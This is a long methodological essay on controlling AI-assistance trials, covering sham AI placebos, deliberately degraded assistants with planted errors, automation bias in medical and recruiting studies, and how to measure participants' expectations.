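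The 27 people in the analysis expected an average of 480 points with the device and 347 without it, but they didn't turn over clearly more cards when they thought the device was on. Only those who expected the largest gains took more risks. The subtitle, *Anticipating cognitive augmentation increases risk-taking behavior*, therefore overstates the result. The study didn't randomly assign expectations, and in such a small sample a few people could produce the pattern. A statistical model that left out expectations fitted the data at least as well.

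In the belief check, 14 of the 27 participants said they had fully believed in the device, 11 had been slightly suspicious, one hadn't believed in it and one didn't answer. One of the suspicious participants accepted that the device was doing something but doubted that it helped. Researchers can miss this difference if they ask only whether people believed in the system, even though the expected benefit is what should affect behaviour.

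In the mouse study, published in 2026, 28 participants clicked on targets of different sizes and distances, one of the most thoroughly tested tasks in computing research. Under Fitts' law, the time to reach a target rises with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width, so researchers can combine speed and accuracy into a single rate in bits per second. Participants used the same mouse with no AI, with an AI that supposedly smoothed their movements, and with an AI that supposedly read signals from a sensor on their other hand.

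| Study | People analysed | Expected result, sham against none | Measured result, sham against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 24.4 against 21.1 puzzles | 24.5 against 24.3 puzzles |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 (58 for performance) | 142 against 130 letters out of 200 (estimates before and after, averaged) | 90.1% against 89.4% correct |
| Villa and colleagues | 27 | 480 against 347 points | No clear difference in cards turned over |
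| *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* | 28 | 5.6 against 3.6 out of 7 (both shams) | 5.57 and 5.60 against 5.54 bits per second |

All four shams raised expectations, but none had a large effect on performance. Some people in the mouse study still described the supposedly smoothed pointer as faster or more intuitive. With 28 people, the researchers could expect to detect only medium-sized or larger effects, but the measured differences were tiny.

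Other work cited in the mouse study had similar results. Leffrang and Mueller found in 2023 that labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. In a 2018 study, fake controls for a social media feed made users more satisfied, but a 2025 paper by Hsu and colleagues found that this effect is not always strong.

The results suggest that belief adds little to performance on quick, simple tasks like these, but they are weak evidence about its effect over a week of programming.

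### A sham in the operating room

None of these studies included a working AI, so none used its sham as a control. Colonoscopy provides a better test of sham AI as a control. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can point out suspicious spots in the video.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, randomly assigned patients at a Chinese hospital to a real detection system or a sham. An observer watched the system's output on a second monitor, hidden from the doctor, and reported the alerts, so neither doctors nor patients knew which system was in use. This blinding works only if the sham also produces alerts, because doctors would soon guess the assignment if the observer never reported any.

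Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients with the real system (34%) and in 132 of 478 with the sham (28%). The odds ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). Both groups of doctors worked with an observer and couldn't tell whether their system was real or a sham, so the difference can't be due to extra effort or complacency from knowing that the AI was on.

The gain is close to that in trials without a sham. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials comparing AI with standard colonoscopy, in which the detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, a ratio of 1.21. The rates in the trial by Wang and colleagues give a ratio of 1.23. This similarity suggests that expectations explain little of the benefit in the unblinded trials. But the confidence interval for the sham trial's ratio is about 1.02 to 1.49, so expectations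 could still explain a good part of that benefit.

A sham may also change how doctors work. A doctor who thinks an AI is checking the video may look less carefully, and false alerts could distract her. If the sham group did worse than it would have with ordinary colonoscopy, the trial exaggerated the benefit of adding AI to normal practice. But an alert in the wrong place might also prompt a doctor to look again and find something real. A third group with ordinary colonoscopy would show whether the sham itself affected doctors' performance.

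To keep the doctors blinded, an observer passed on the AI's alerts, which made the observer part of the treatment. The trial therefore tested a slightly different product from the one hospitals use, which marks the doctor's own screen. An alert from another person may be easier to notice or harder to ignore.

That may be one reason why few researchers have copied the design. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a later trial, tested AI that marked the doctor's own screen. The doctors would have noticed whether the AI was on, and the researchers blinded only the pathologists who examined the tissue. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials, with 38,986 patients in total, that compared colonoscopy with and without AI. The evidence that AI helps has grown greatly since 2020, but much less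 of it separates the system's effect from that of the doctor's expectations.

Doctors' expectations don't guarantee a benefit from AI, even in a trial without a sham. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes a trial of 1,399 people, enrolled between December 2023 and March 2025, in which doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with AI and 53.9% without it. Detection was already high without AI, which probably left less room for either the system or the doctors' expectations to improve it.

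*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* sets out a plan for a double-blind trial in which radiologists look for aneurysms (weak, bulging blood vessels) in brain scans with help from either a real AI or a sham. The researchers argue that in an unblinded trial, doctors may feel pressure to outdo the AI or may rely on it too much. They knew of only two earlier blinded randomised trials of medical AI, one in colonoscopy and one in heart ultrasound. The paper reports no results.

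### Why a fake chatbot is hard to build

A detection system shows the user little more than marks on a screen, and users know that real systems sometimes mark the wrong spot, so a sham that marks harmless spots looks like an imperfect product. Users usually don't notice when the sham misses a growth, because they would have had to find it themselves. The same is true of software that highlights doubtful passages in a document.

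Adaptive systems are also easy to fake, because users rarely know what would have happened without them. Kosch and colleagues thought participants might notice that the system that supposedly made puzzles easier after mistakes was fake, since anyone could check whether the next word was shorter. Participants still gave it 4.3 out of 7 for adapting well. People who knew that nothing was adapting gave 3.5, so random variation looks somewhat like adaptation even when people aren't told to expect it.

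Chatbot users can test the system with every message. They can usually tell whether a reply addresses their question, even if they can't tell whether it is correct, and many know from daily use how a real chatbot responds. If each exchange had only a 5% chance of exposing a sham, half of users would find out within about 14 exchanges, and 95% within about 60.

No kind of answer works well for a fake chatbot. Vague replies or refusals quickly show users that it is useless. Relevant and correct replies help them, so it is no longer a placebo. Replies that are relevant but wrong may be convincing, but they can do harm, which makes the control a degraded assistant. In their forecasting trial, Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a compromise, a weak model that could hold a conversation but was instructed not to give forecasts.

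A sham is more practical for AI that works in the background. For example, researchers could tell people that an AI is reordering their search results but leave the results unchanged. This could show whether believing they have AI help makes people search harder, but it wouldn't provide the missing control for a chatbot that writes the answer.

Sham studies also tend to recruit people who are easy to convince. Villa and colleagues avoided anyone who knew about brain recording or augmentation devices, and Kloft and colleagues excluded people with a background in computer science. The mouse study fooled a group who were almost all students in technical and related subjects, but a trial of coding assistants would have to fool professional programmers about a tool they use every day.

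### Deceiving participants

Placebo studies of AI depend on lying to participants. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that the lie is harmless, that the study would be impossible without it and that participants learn the truth at the end. An ethics committee heard this argument and approved the mouse study, whose participants could withdraw their consent after the debriefing.

Participants' second choice, whether to let researchers use their data after learning of the deception, means little if they feel pressure to say yes. Villa and colleagues kept each person's decision secret from the experimenter and made sure it didn't affect payment. One of their 30 participants refused. Allowing refusals protects participants but may slightly bias the results, since people who feel foolish about having been deceived may be the most likely to withdraw.

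One deception also tends to lead to others. Villa and colleagues cited real research papers as evidence that their device worked, and told participants that their pay would depend on their scores in a game that the researchers had rigged, though everyone received the standard rate. In the mouse study, the researchers asked people to confirm that they had no heart or circulation problems, partly to make the fake sensor more believable, and excluded one person on that basis. A debriefing has to correct all of this, or participants may go on believing, for example, that inaudible sounds improve the mind.

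A sham system can do more harm when other people depend on the participant's work. A fake alert in a word game wastes a few seconds, but one during a medical examination could lead to an unnecessary procedure or distract a doctor from a real problem. Kosch and colleagues accept that a sham can be unethical, for example when vulnerable patients need a working treatment. They suggest instead measuring participants' expectations beforehand and adjusting for them statistically. This avoids deception, but researchers may attribute the effects of skill to belief, because capable people often expect to do well and then do so.

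Researchers can run a placebo-controlled trial without lying if they tell all participants that they will get either a real system or a sham, and conceal only which one. Both groups then have the same reason to expect help, although people told they have a 50% chance of real help may be less enthusiastic than people who know their product is real. This works for alerts that a doctor can't easily verify, but participants warned that their chatbot could be a sham might spend their first few messages finding out whether it was.

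## Degraded assistants and planted errors

Researchers use degraded assistants for two purposes. Some give one to the control group, so that everyone in the trial has an assistant, and measure how much better people do with the normal version. Others plant errors in an assistant's advice to find out whether people notice them.

### Ways to make an assistant worse

The simplest method is to attach wrong labels. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. Nothing in a wrong label shows that it is wrong, so a radiologist can catch it only by reading the image herself.

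A biased model gives users more clues to its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians predictions from models deliberately trained to be biased. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Any single prediction could look normal, but someone who saw several might spot the pattern. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on, and these were sometimes plainly irrelevant, such as areas of low bone density.

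Researchers can also use a less accurate model and tell people so. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua told recruiters that their AI was right either about 85% or about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how often to expect an error, but didn't know which of the AI's answers would be wrong.

Researchers usually degrade an LLM's advice through hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave (2026) used them in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to make a chatbot right on some reasoning questions and wrong on others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Users may expose a mistake by questioning a chatbot, but the chatbot can also defend its answer. Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than a single line stating the answer,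 so experiments with wrong labels may understate the effect of wrong advice from an LLM.

Researchers can also damage only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which physicians saw the AI's usual insulin doses but weren't told that the reasons given for them had been shuffled. Because the doses are unchanged, this method tests whether people read the reasons at all.

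### How often the advice has to be right

Let q be the share of advice that is right, a people's accuracy after right advice, and b their accuracy after wrong advice. Their overall accuracy is then:

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose a is 0.85, b is 0.45 and people without an assistant are right 70% of the time. With a good assistant (q = 0.9), accuracy is 0.765 + 0.045 = 0.81, which is 11 percentage points higher than without an assistant. With a degraded assistant (q = 0.5), it is 0.425 + 0.225 = 0.65, which is 5 points lower than without one.

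The break-even point is the q at which the assistant neither helps nor harms:

q = (unaided accuracy − b) / (a − b) = (0.70 − 0.45) / (0.85 − 0.45) = 0.625

Even an assistant that is right 60% of the time would therefore leave these people slightly worse off.

The gap between a and b measures how much the advice sways people. Someone who accepts all the advice has a = 1 and b = 0, so her accuracy is q. For someone who ignores it, a and b are equal if the AI's errors fall on cases of average difficulty.

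*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides figures for the formula. People answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw explanations written by an LLM answered correctly 89.2% of the time when the AI was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, which matches the 72.5% in the study. People who saw the predictions without explanations were right only 48.5% of the time, less than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

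Break-even points differ a lot between tasks. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, access to one raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. The break-even point was therefore 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5%. Both effects are averages over everyone with access, including people who didn't consult the chatbot on a given question.

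### A harmful control inflates the benefit

In the worked example, the good assistant beats no tool by 11 points and beats the degraded assistant by 16. If a and b are the same for both assistants, the good assistant's lead over the degraded one can be calculated without unaided accuracy. It equals the difference in q times the gap between a and b, which here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 American hospital clinicians judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases based on real patients. They did two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 2.9 points higher with the standard model and 11.3 points lower with the biased one.

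If Jabbour and colleagues had used only the biased model as their control, the standard model would have seemed to add 14.2 points, nearly five times its benefit over no AI. They wanted to measure the harm of biased advice, so they had good reason to include unaided cases. But the unaided cases came first, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the standard model's small gain over no AI.

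The table gives the same two comparisons for several experiments, in percentage points of accuracy. The right-hand column is calculated from the results against no AI.

| | Better AI against no AI | Better AI against worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | +11 | +16 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, without heatmaps | +2.9 | +14.2 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with heatmaps | +4.4 | +13.5 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | +25 | +40 |
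| Dell’Acqua | +2.1 | −1.0 |

The last row shows the opposite pattern. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for mathematical ability alone. He scored their choices on the last 32 applications against the candidates' results in an international skills test. Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. The 85%-accurate AI added 2.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the 75%-accurate AI added 3.1, which was. If the weaker AI had been the only control, the better AI would have looked useless or slightly harmful.

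The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored higher, at the edge of statistical significance. Dell'Acqua argues that good advice makes people stop paying attention. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 for those with the better AI. They also followed the AI's recommendations less often (53% of the time, against 74%).

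That explanation doesn't fit the results very well. Recruiters who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right about 85% of the time, but the group was right only about 74% of the time. They lost more accuracy by overruling good recommendations than by accepting bad ones. Paying closer attention would have helped only if it had also made them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

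In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI. Ethan Mollick writes in his popular book *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse ones, in a passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*.

### Testing whether people notice

Dratsch and colleagues built up trust by supplying the right category with each of the first ten mammograms. They then supplied a wrong category with 12 of the next 40. The last column below applies the formula to those 40, with q = 0.7.

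| Radiologists | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the planted errors revealed a difference in skill. Without those errors, the beginners would have looked nearly as good as radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average.

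The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap in accuracy among the inexperienced radiologists includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included that missing comparison by having nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and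 the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

False reassurance may be harder to resist than a false alarm, because it gives the reader no particular spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also looked at those images less. This suggests that at least some of them missed the cancer because they didn't search properly, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the AI.

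The newer trials plant errors in advice from LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The physicians given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

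Both groups had the same six cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. If correct advice was equally useful in both groups, the formula implies a score of about 62% on the three cases with planted errors. But a physician who catches one error may start to doubt the correct advice too, in which case part of the loss would come from the cases without errors. Comparing the two groups on only the three cases without errors would show whether this happened.

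Nobody in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. They also don't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group.

### Agreement is not always reliance

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count includes any residents who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it is probably too high.

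Recording people's answers before they see the advice avoids the problem. Researchers can then measure how often people switch to the AI's answer (the switch fraction) or, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it (the weight of advice), according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it than they would be in ordinary use.

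The trial of CORA, the medical question-answering system, recorded first answers in this way. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time. Those whose first answer was right kept it 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* also reports that these rates depended heavily on the sources CORA cited. When physicians thought that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23. Physicians made those judgments themselves, so the comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that b depends greatly on how plausible an error looks, and that planting crude errors may make people seem more alert than they would be to plausible ones.

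### Feedback, incentives and warnings

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant only if they find out that it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students discussed five questions with an adviser and learned the right answer after each one. The adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against the student's initial answer.

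On the fifth question, students adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if its first four answers had all been right and 61% of the time if they had all been wrong. The 61% overstates the adviser's influence, because students had little confidence on that question and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, the adviser persuaded some students after four wrong answers.

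Without feedback, students couldn't tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report persuasion rates of 67% for helpful advisers and 21% for unhelpful ones when people received feedback, but 38% and 48% when they didn't. A planted-error trial in which people are told the right answers therefore measures how quickly they learn. Withholding the answers is closer to many everyday uses, in which people never find out what the right answer was.

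In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other participants rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which one mattered.

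Explanations helped clinicians less in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Pakistani trial's researchers are now testing a different safeguard, which combines a reminder of the model's usual accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals for each case. Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* listed the new trial as recruiting 50 participants in March 2026.

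### Error rates unlike those in real use

Planted errors tend to be much more frequent than the errors a good product makes. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment and half of the recommendations that one group received in the Pakistani trial. The reason is partly practical, since at an error rate of 2%, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed to show each radiologist 600 mammograms to include 12 errors.

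The values of a and b can change with q, so those measured in such a trial may not predict accuracy at a realistic q. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.45, the formula gives an accuracy of 83% for an assistant that is right 95% of the time. But if errors are so rare that people stop checking, b might fall to 0.25. Overall accuracy would then drop by only one point, to 82%, while the share of the AI's errors that lead to a wrong answer would rise from 55% to 75%. A trial that measures only average accuracy could easily miss that change.

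The recruiter experiment gives some evidence that a and b change. Each recommendation was a yes or a no, so both values can be calculated from the share of recommendations that recruiters followed and the share of decisions they got right. With the better AI, a is about 0.78 and b is about 0.52. With the weaker AI, they are about 0.69 and 0.95. The 0.95 is hard to believe, because it means recruiters caught nearly all of the weaker AI's mistakes on candidates whom their instructions described as close calls. One of the underlying figures may be wrong, but the recruiters clearly treated the two AIs differently.

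A real AI's errors also tend to fall on harder cases. CORA was wrong on about one question in eight. Before seeing its answer, physicians were right 73% of the time on the questions CORA got right, but only 52% of the time on those it got wrong. After seeing it, their accuracy rose to 90% on the first group and fell to 34% on the second, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18 points. Comparing the 34% with their overall unaided accuracy of 71% would make the drop look about twice as large.

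Errors that researchers plant at random fall on both easy and hard cases. People are more likely to catch an error on an easy case, but missing it lowers their accuracy more, because they would probably have been right without advice. To imitate a real product, researchers could collect its mistakes and show participants the same cases with the same wrong answers. Each case should also appear with right advice for some participants and with no advice for others, so that differences in difficulty between cases cancel out.

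Real systems can be wrong very often, especially on cases outside their strengths. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a trial of 22 Japanese physicians in January 2021, in which the AI's list of ten suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases. A high error rate in a trial can therefore be realistic, but researchers need to say which users of AI would face a similar rate.

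### Secrecy and safety

A planted-error test works only if participants don't know where the errors are, which conflicts with openness about the trial. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the advance registration of the Pakistani trial, describes the deliberate errors in its summary and gives the number of flawed cases in a field marked as hidden. A physician who looked up the trial could have learned what to expect.

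General warnings may do little to weaken the deception. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct. Most students still followed bad advice. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and gave everyone a list of the questions with the correct answers. The list was especially important because using a chatbot can raise people's confidence even after errors, as Shaw and Nave found.

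The medical studies with planted errors used written cases or old images, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. With real patients, the 11.3-point loss from the biased model would mean about one extra wrong judgment in every nine. Researchers could not defend those errors just to create a control group, especially when an older model or ordinary care would also serve.

A hospital can still test its staff's vigilance during real work by slipping archived scans with known diagnoses into the daily queue, along with wrong AI suggestions, and removing them before anyone acts on the reports. Staff would have to agree in advance to occasional tests, and the extra scans would take time away from waiting patients. For live cases, researchers can record doctors' first opinions and follow what happens when the AI makes its own mistakes. This takes much longer because they have to wait for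 the errors, but it exposes patients only to errors the product already makes.

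## Whether a substitute tool equalizes expectations, novelty and attention

Researchers who give the control group a substitute tool hope the two groups' experiences will differ only in the AI itself. Psychologists have long used substitutes for the same reason in trials of cognitive training, which uses computer games and exercises to try to improve skills such as memory and attention. Participants in those trials often expected less from the substitute than from the real training.

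### Different games, different expectations

In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), Boot, Simons and colleagues argue that an active control rules out a placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement. Their main example is research in which people who practised an action video game improved more on tests of vision and attention than people who spent the same time on a slower game.

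The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes two surveys by Boot and colleagues, each of 200 people. Participants watched a short video of either an action game (Unreal Tournament) or a typical control game (Tetris or The Sims), then watched videos of the tests and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. They expected more from the action game on exactly the tests where the trials had found larger gains.

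Expectations also varied from test to test. According to Big Think's *Placebo Effects*, people expected Tetris to help more than the action game with mentally rotating shapes, and they expected The Sims to help with storytelling. A control can therefore match the treatment in how much people expect it to help on one outcome but not on another.

The surveys show that having the control group play a different game doesn't rule out expectations as an explanation for the trials' results. They don't show that expectations caused those results. People may be good at guessing what a fast game trains, just as most would guess that running improves stamina. The respondents had also only watched a video, and ten hours of play might have changed their minds.

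To test whether expectations can change results, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) varied them separately from the training in *Expectation effects in working memory training*. About 125 people practised either a memory exercise or trivia questions. The researchers led some people in each group to expect improvement and others to expect decline, by telling them so and giving them experiences that seemed to confirm it. On a seven-point scale, belief in the training averaged 5.2 after the positive message and 4.1 after the negative one, so the negative message left people close to neutral instead of expecting decline.

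On a set of ten tests, people with higher expectations improved more, regardless of which training they did. The effect of expectations was about as large as that of the memory training, but the evidence for an expectation effect is borderline. The published P value of 0.044 is half what the test statistic gives, because the researchers counted only results in the direction they had predicted. A test that combines ten outcomes has no single direction, so a P value of about 0.09 seems more appropriate. The same correction raises the P value for the memory training from 0.027 to about 0.05.

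### Search engines and older models as substitutes

A search engine is unlikely to create the same expectations as a new chatbot. Most people have used search engines for years, and a participant who gets one in a trial of AI will probably realize she is in the comparison group.

Recruitment can make the disappointment worse. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) describes an experiment in which people who answered an advertisement for brain training later gained more from the training than people who answered a neutral advertisement. The two groups were similar in intelligence and motivation, but the first group believed more strongly that people can raise their intelligence. An advertisement for an AI study may likewise attract people who believe in AI, and they have the most reason to be disappointed if they get a search engine.

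Masurovsky distinguishes controls that lack only the supposed active ingredient from controls that merely resemble the treatment. For example, researchers testing a game that made players do two tasks at once used a one-task version as the control, which is a closer match than a dice game used as the control for a card game. Similarly, an older model in the same chat window is a closer match for a new model than a search engine is.

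Even a substitute that looks much like the tested tool may not produce equal expectations. In *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial with older adults, most participants assumed they were in the experimental group, so the control training was apparently convincing. But few of them would have known what the real training looked like, whereas many people know what the latest chatbots can do and may find last year's model disappointing.

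Attention is easier to equalize because researchers largely control it. They can give search users and chatbot users equally long introductions and the same number of check-ins, all led by the same person. A chatbot may still praise a user's question, which a search engine won't do, but it seems reasonable to count that praise as part of the chatbot's effect.

### Beliefs and workload over eight weeks

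The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides rare evidence of how these feelings develop over a long period with working tools. Everyone took an LLM course beforehand, which gave both groups some practice but also showed people in the future internet-only group what they would be missing.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped, while the LLM group became less convinced that the LLMs were helping.

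The internet group's growing belief in LLMs could have discouraged its members, but the workload ratings show little sign of this. Each day, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, for every task they worked on. The table shows average ratings.

| | Internet, week 1 | Internet, week 8 | LLM, week 1 | LLM, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
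| Effort | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Own performance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Frustration fell in both groups, and effort fell less in the internet group than in the LLM group. Attendance was nearly identical, with 64 people in each group coming to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Discouraged people might have skipped more sessions, although hourly pay and a completion bonus gave everyone a reason to come.

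Hong and colleagues describe the groups' ratings as similar, which is fair for effort and frustration. But participants' ratings of their own performance differed between the groups by 0.8 points in the first week, about half a standard deviation. With about 75 people in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the groups may have felt differently about their work from the start. The ratings are also hard to compare because participants chose which tasks to work on. The LLM group got further on most tasks, so they may have been rating harder work by the end.

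The trial leaves two gaps in the evidence on expectations. The first survey took place in the fifth session, when everyone already knew their group, so we don't know what people expected before assignment. The questions about belief were about LLMs, so they show how much the internet group felt it was missing but not how well it expected to do with the tool it had, which an expectancy effect also depends on.

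### Measuring expectations

According to Parong and colleagues, researchers increasingly agree that training studies should try to match the groups' expectations, measure whether the matching worked and examine whether any remaining difference explains the results. Few trials do this. Masurovsky reviewed 19 trials of cognitive training for older adults, of which nine had an active control and four measured expectations.

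Before the trial, researchers can ask people who won't take part what they expect from each possible control. *Perceptions of Brain Training* surveyed the public on how much various activities improve thinking, so that researchers could choose a control that people expect to help about as much as the treatment. For an AI trial, researchers could show people a short demonstration of each tool and ask what score they expect to get with it.

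*Investigation of a Model-Based Working Memory Training With and Without Distractor Inhibition* reports a check that compared the expectations of 20 volunteers, five for each of four training programmes. Their expectations didn't differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that participants wouldn't recognize the control training. But with only five people per programme, the check could easily have missed even a large difference.

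During the trial, researchers should ask participants what they expect for each outcome separately and in concrete terms, such as the number of correct answers or minutes per report. Someone may expect a search engine to be as good as a chatbot for finding facts but much worse for drafting text.

The timing of the questions matters too. In *The early effects of external and internal strategies on working memory*, people who had just learned a memory strategy expected to improve more during training than the active control group did. The researchers think this was probably because they had introduced the strategy right before asking. A useful schedule for an AI trial would be to ask:

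- **Before assignment:** what score participants would expect with each tool.
- **After assignment, but before they use the tool:** what score they now expect. This shows whether the substitute produced equal expectations.
- **Every week or two:** the same question again, to see whether the groups drift apart.

Expectations can change a lot without creating a gap between groups. In *Self-Perceived Benefits of Cognitive Training in Healthy Older Adults*, ratings of the training's effect on daily life fell from 4.5 beforehand to 3.1 afterwards in the memory training group, and from 4.5 to 3.2 in the active control group. Because ratings fell by about the same amount in both groups, the change is unlikely to have biased the comparison much.

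Researchers have no settled method for checking whether a substitute tool equalizes expectations, novelty and attention. In *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement* (Green, Bavelier and colleagues, 2019), 48 researchers drew up common standards for their field but concluded that they lacked the evidence to recommend a best way to assess expectations. Parong and colleagues note that a placebo can relieve pain even in people who don't report expecting relief, so questionnaires may miss some expectations. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging* (2026) suggests that expectations may act partly through effort and persistence. Researchers can record some of this directly, for example by logging how long people keep working on a hard problem.

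### Why adjusting for later beliefs can mislead

If the groups' expectations differ, researchers can compare people with the same expectations. This comparison can be badly misleading if the researchers measured expectations after people had started using the tools.

Suppose half the participants are skilled and half are not. With search, the skilled score 70 and the unskilled 50. AI adds 10 points for everyone, and beliefs have no effect on scores. Halfway through, researchers ask people how well they expect to do, and everyone scoring at least 60 says "well". That includes all the AI users but only the skilled search users.

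The optimistic AI users average 70, and so do the optimistic search users. But the optimistic AI users are a mixture of skilled and unskilled people, while the optimistic search users are all skilled, so adjusting for belief reduces a real 10-point benefit to zero. The researchers might wrongly conclude that the AI works only through expectations.

Real data can have the same problem. In *Evidence and sources of placebo effects in transcranial direct current stimulation*, people practised a memory task while receiving either a real or a sham current through the scalp. Those who believed the current was real had an average memory span of 6.9, compared with 6.3 for those who believed it was a sham. Their belief may have helped them remember, or they may have concluded that the current was real because they were doing well.

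Adjusting for expectations measured before assignment is safe because neither the assignment nor the tool can have influenced them. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove a difference in expectations that the assignment creates.

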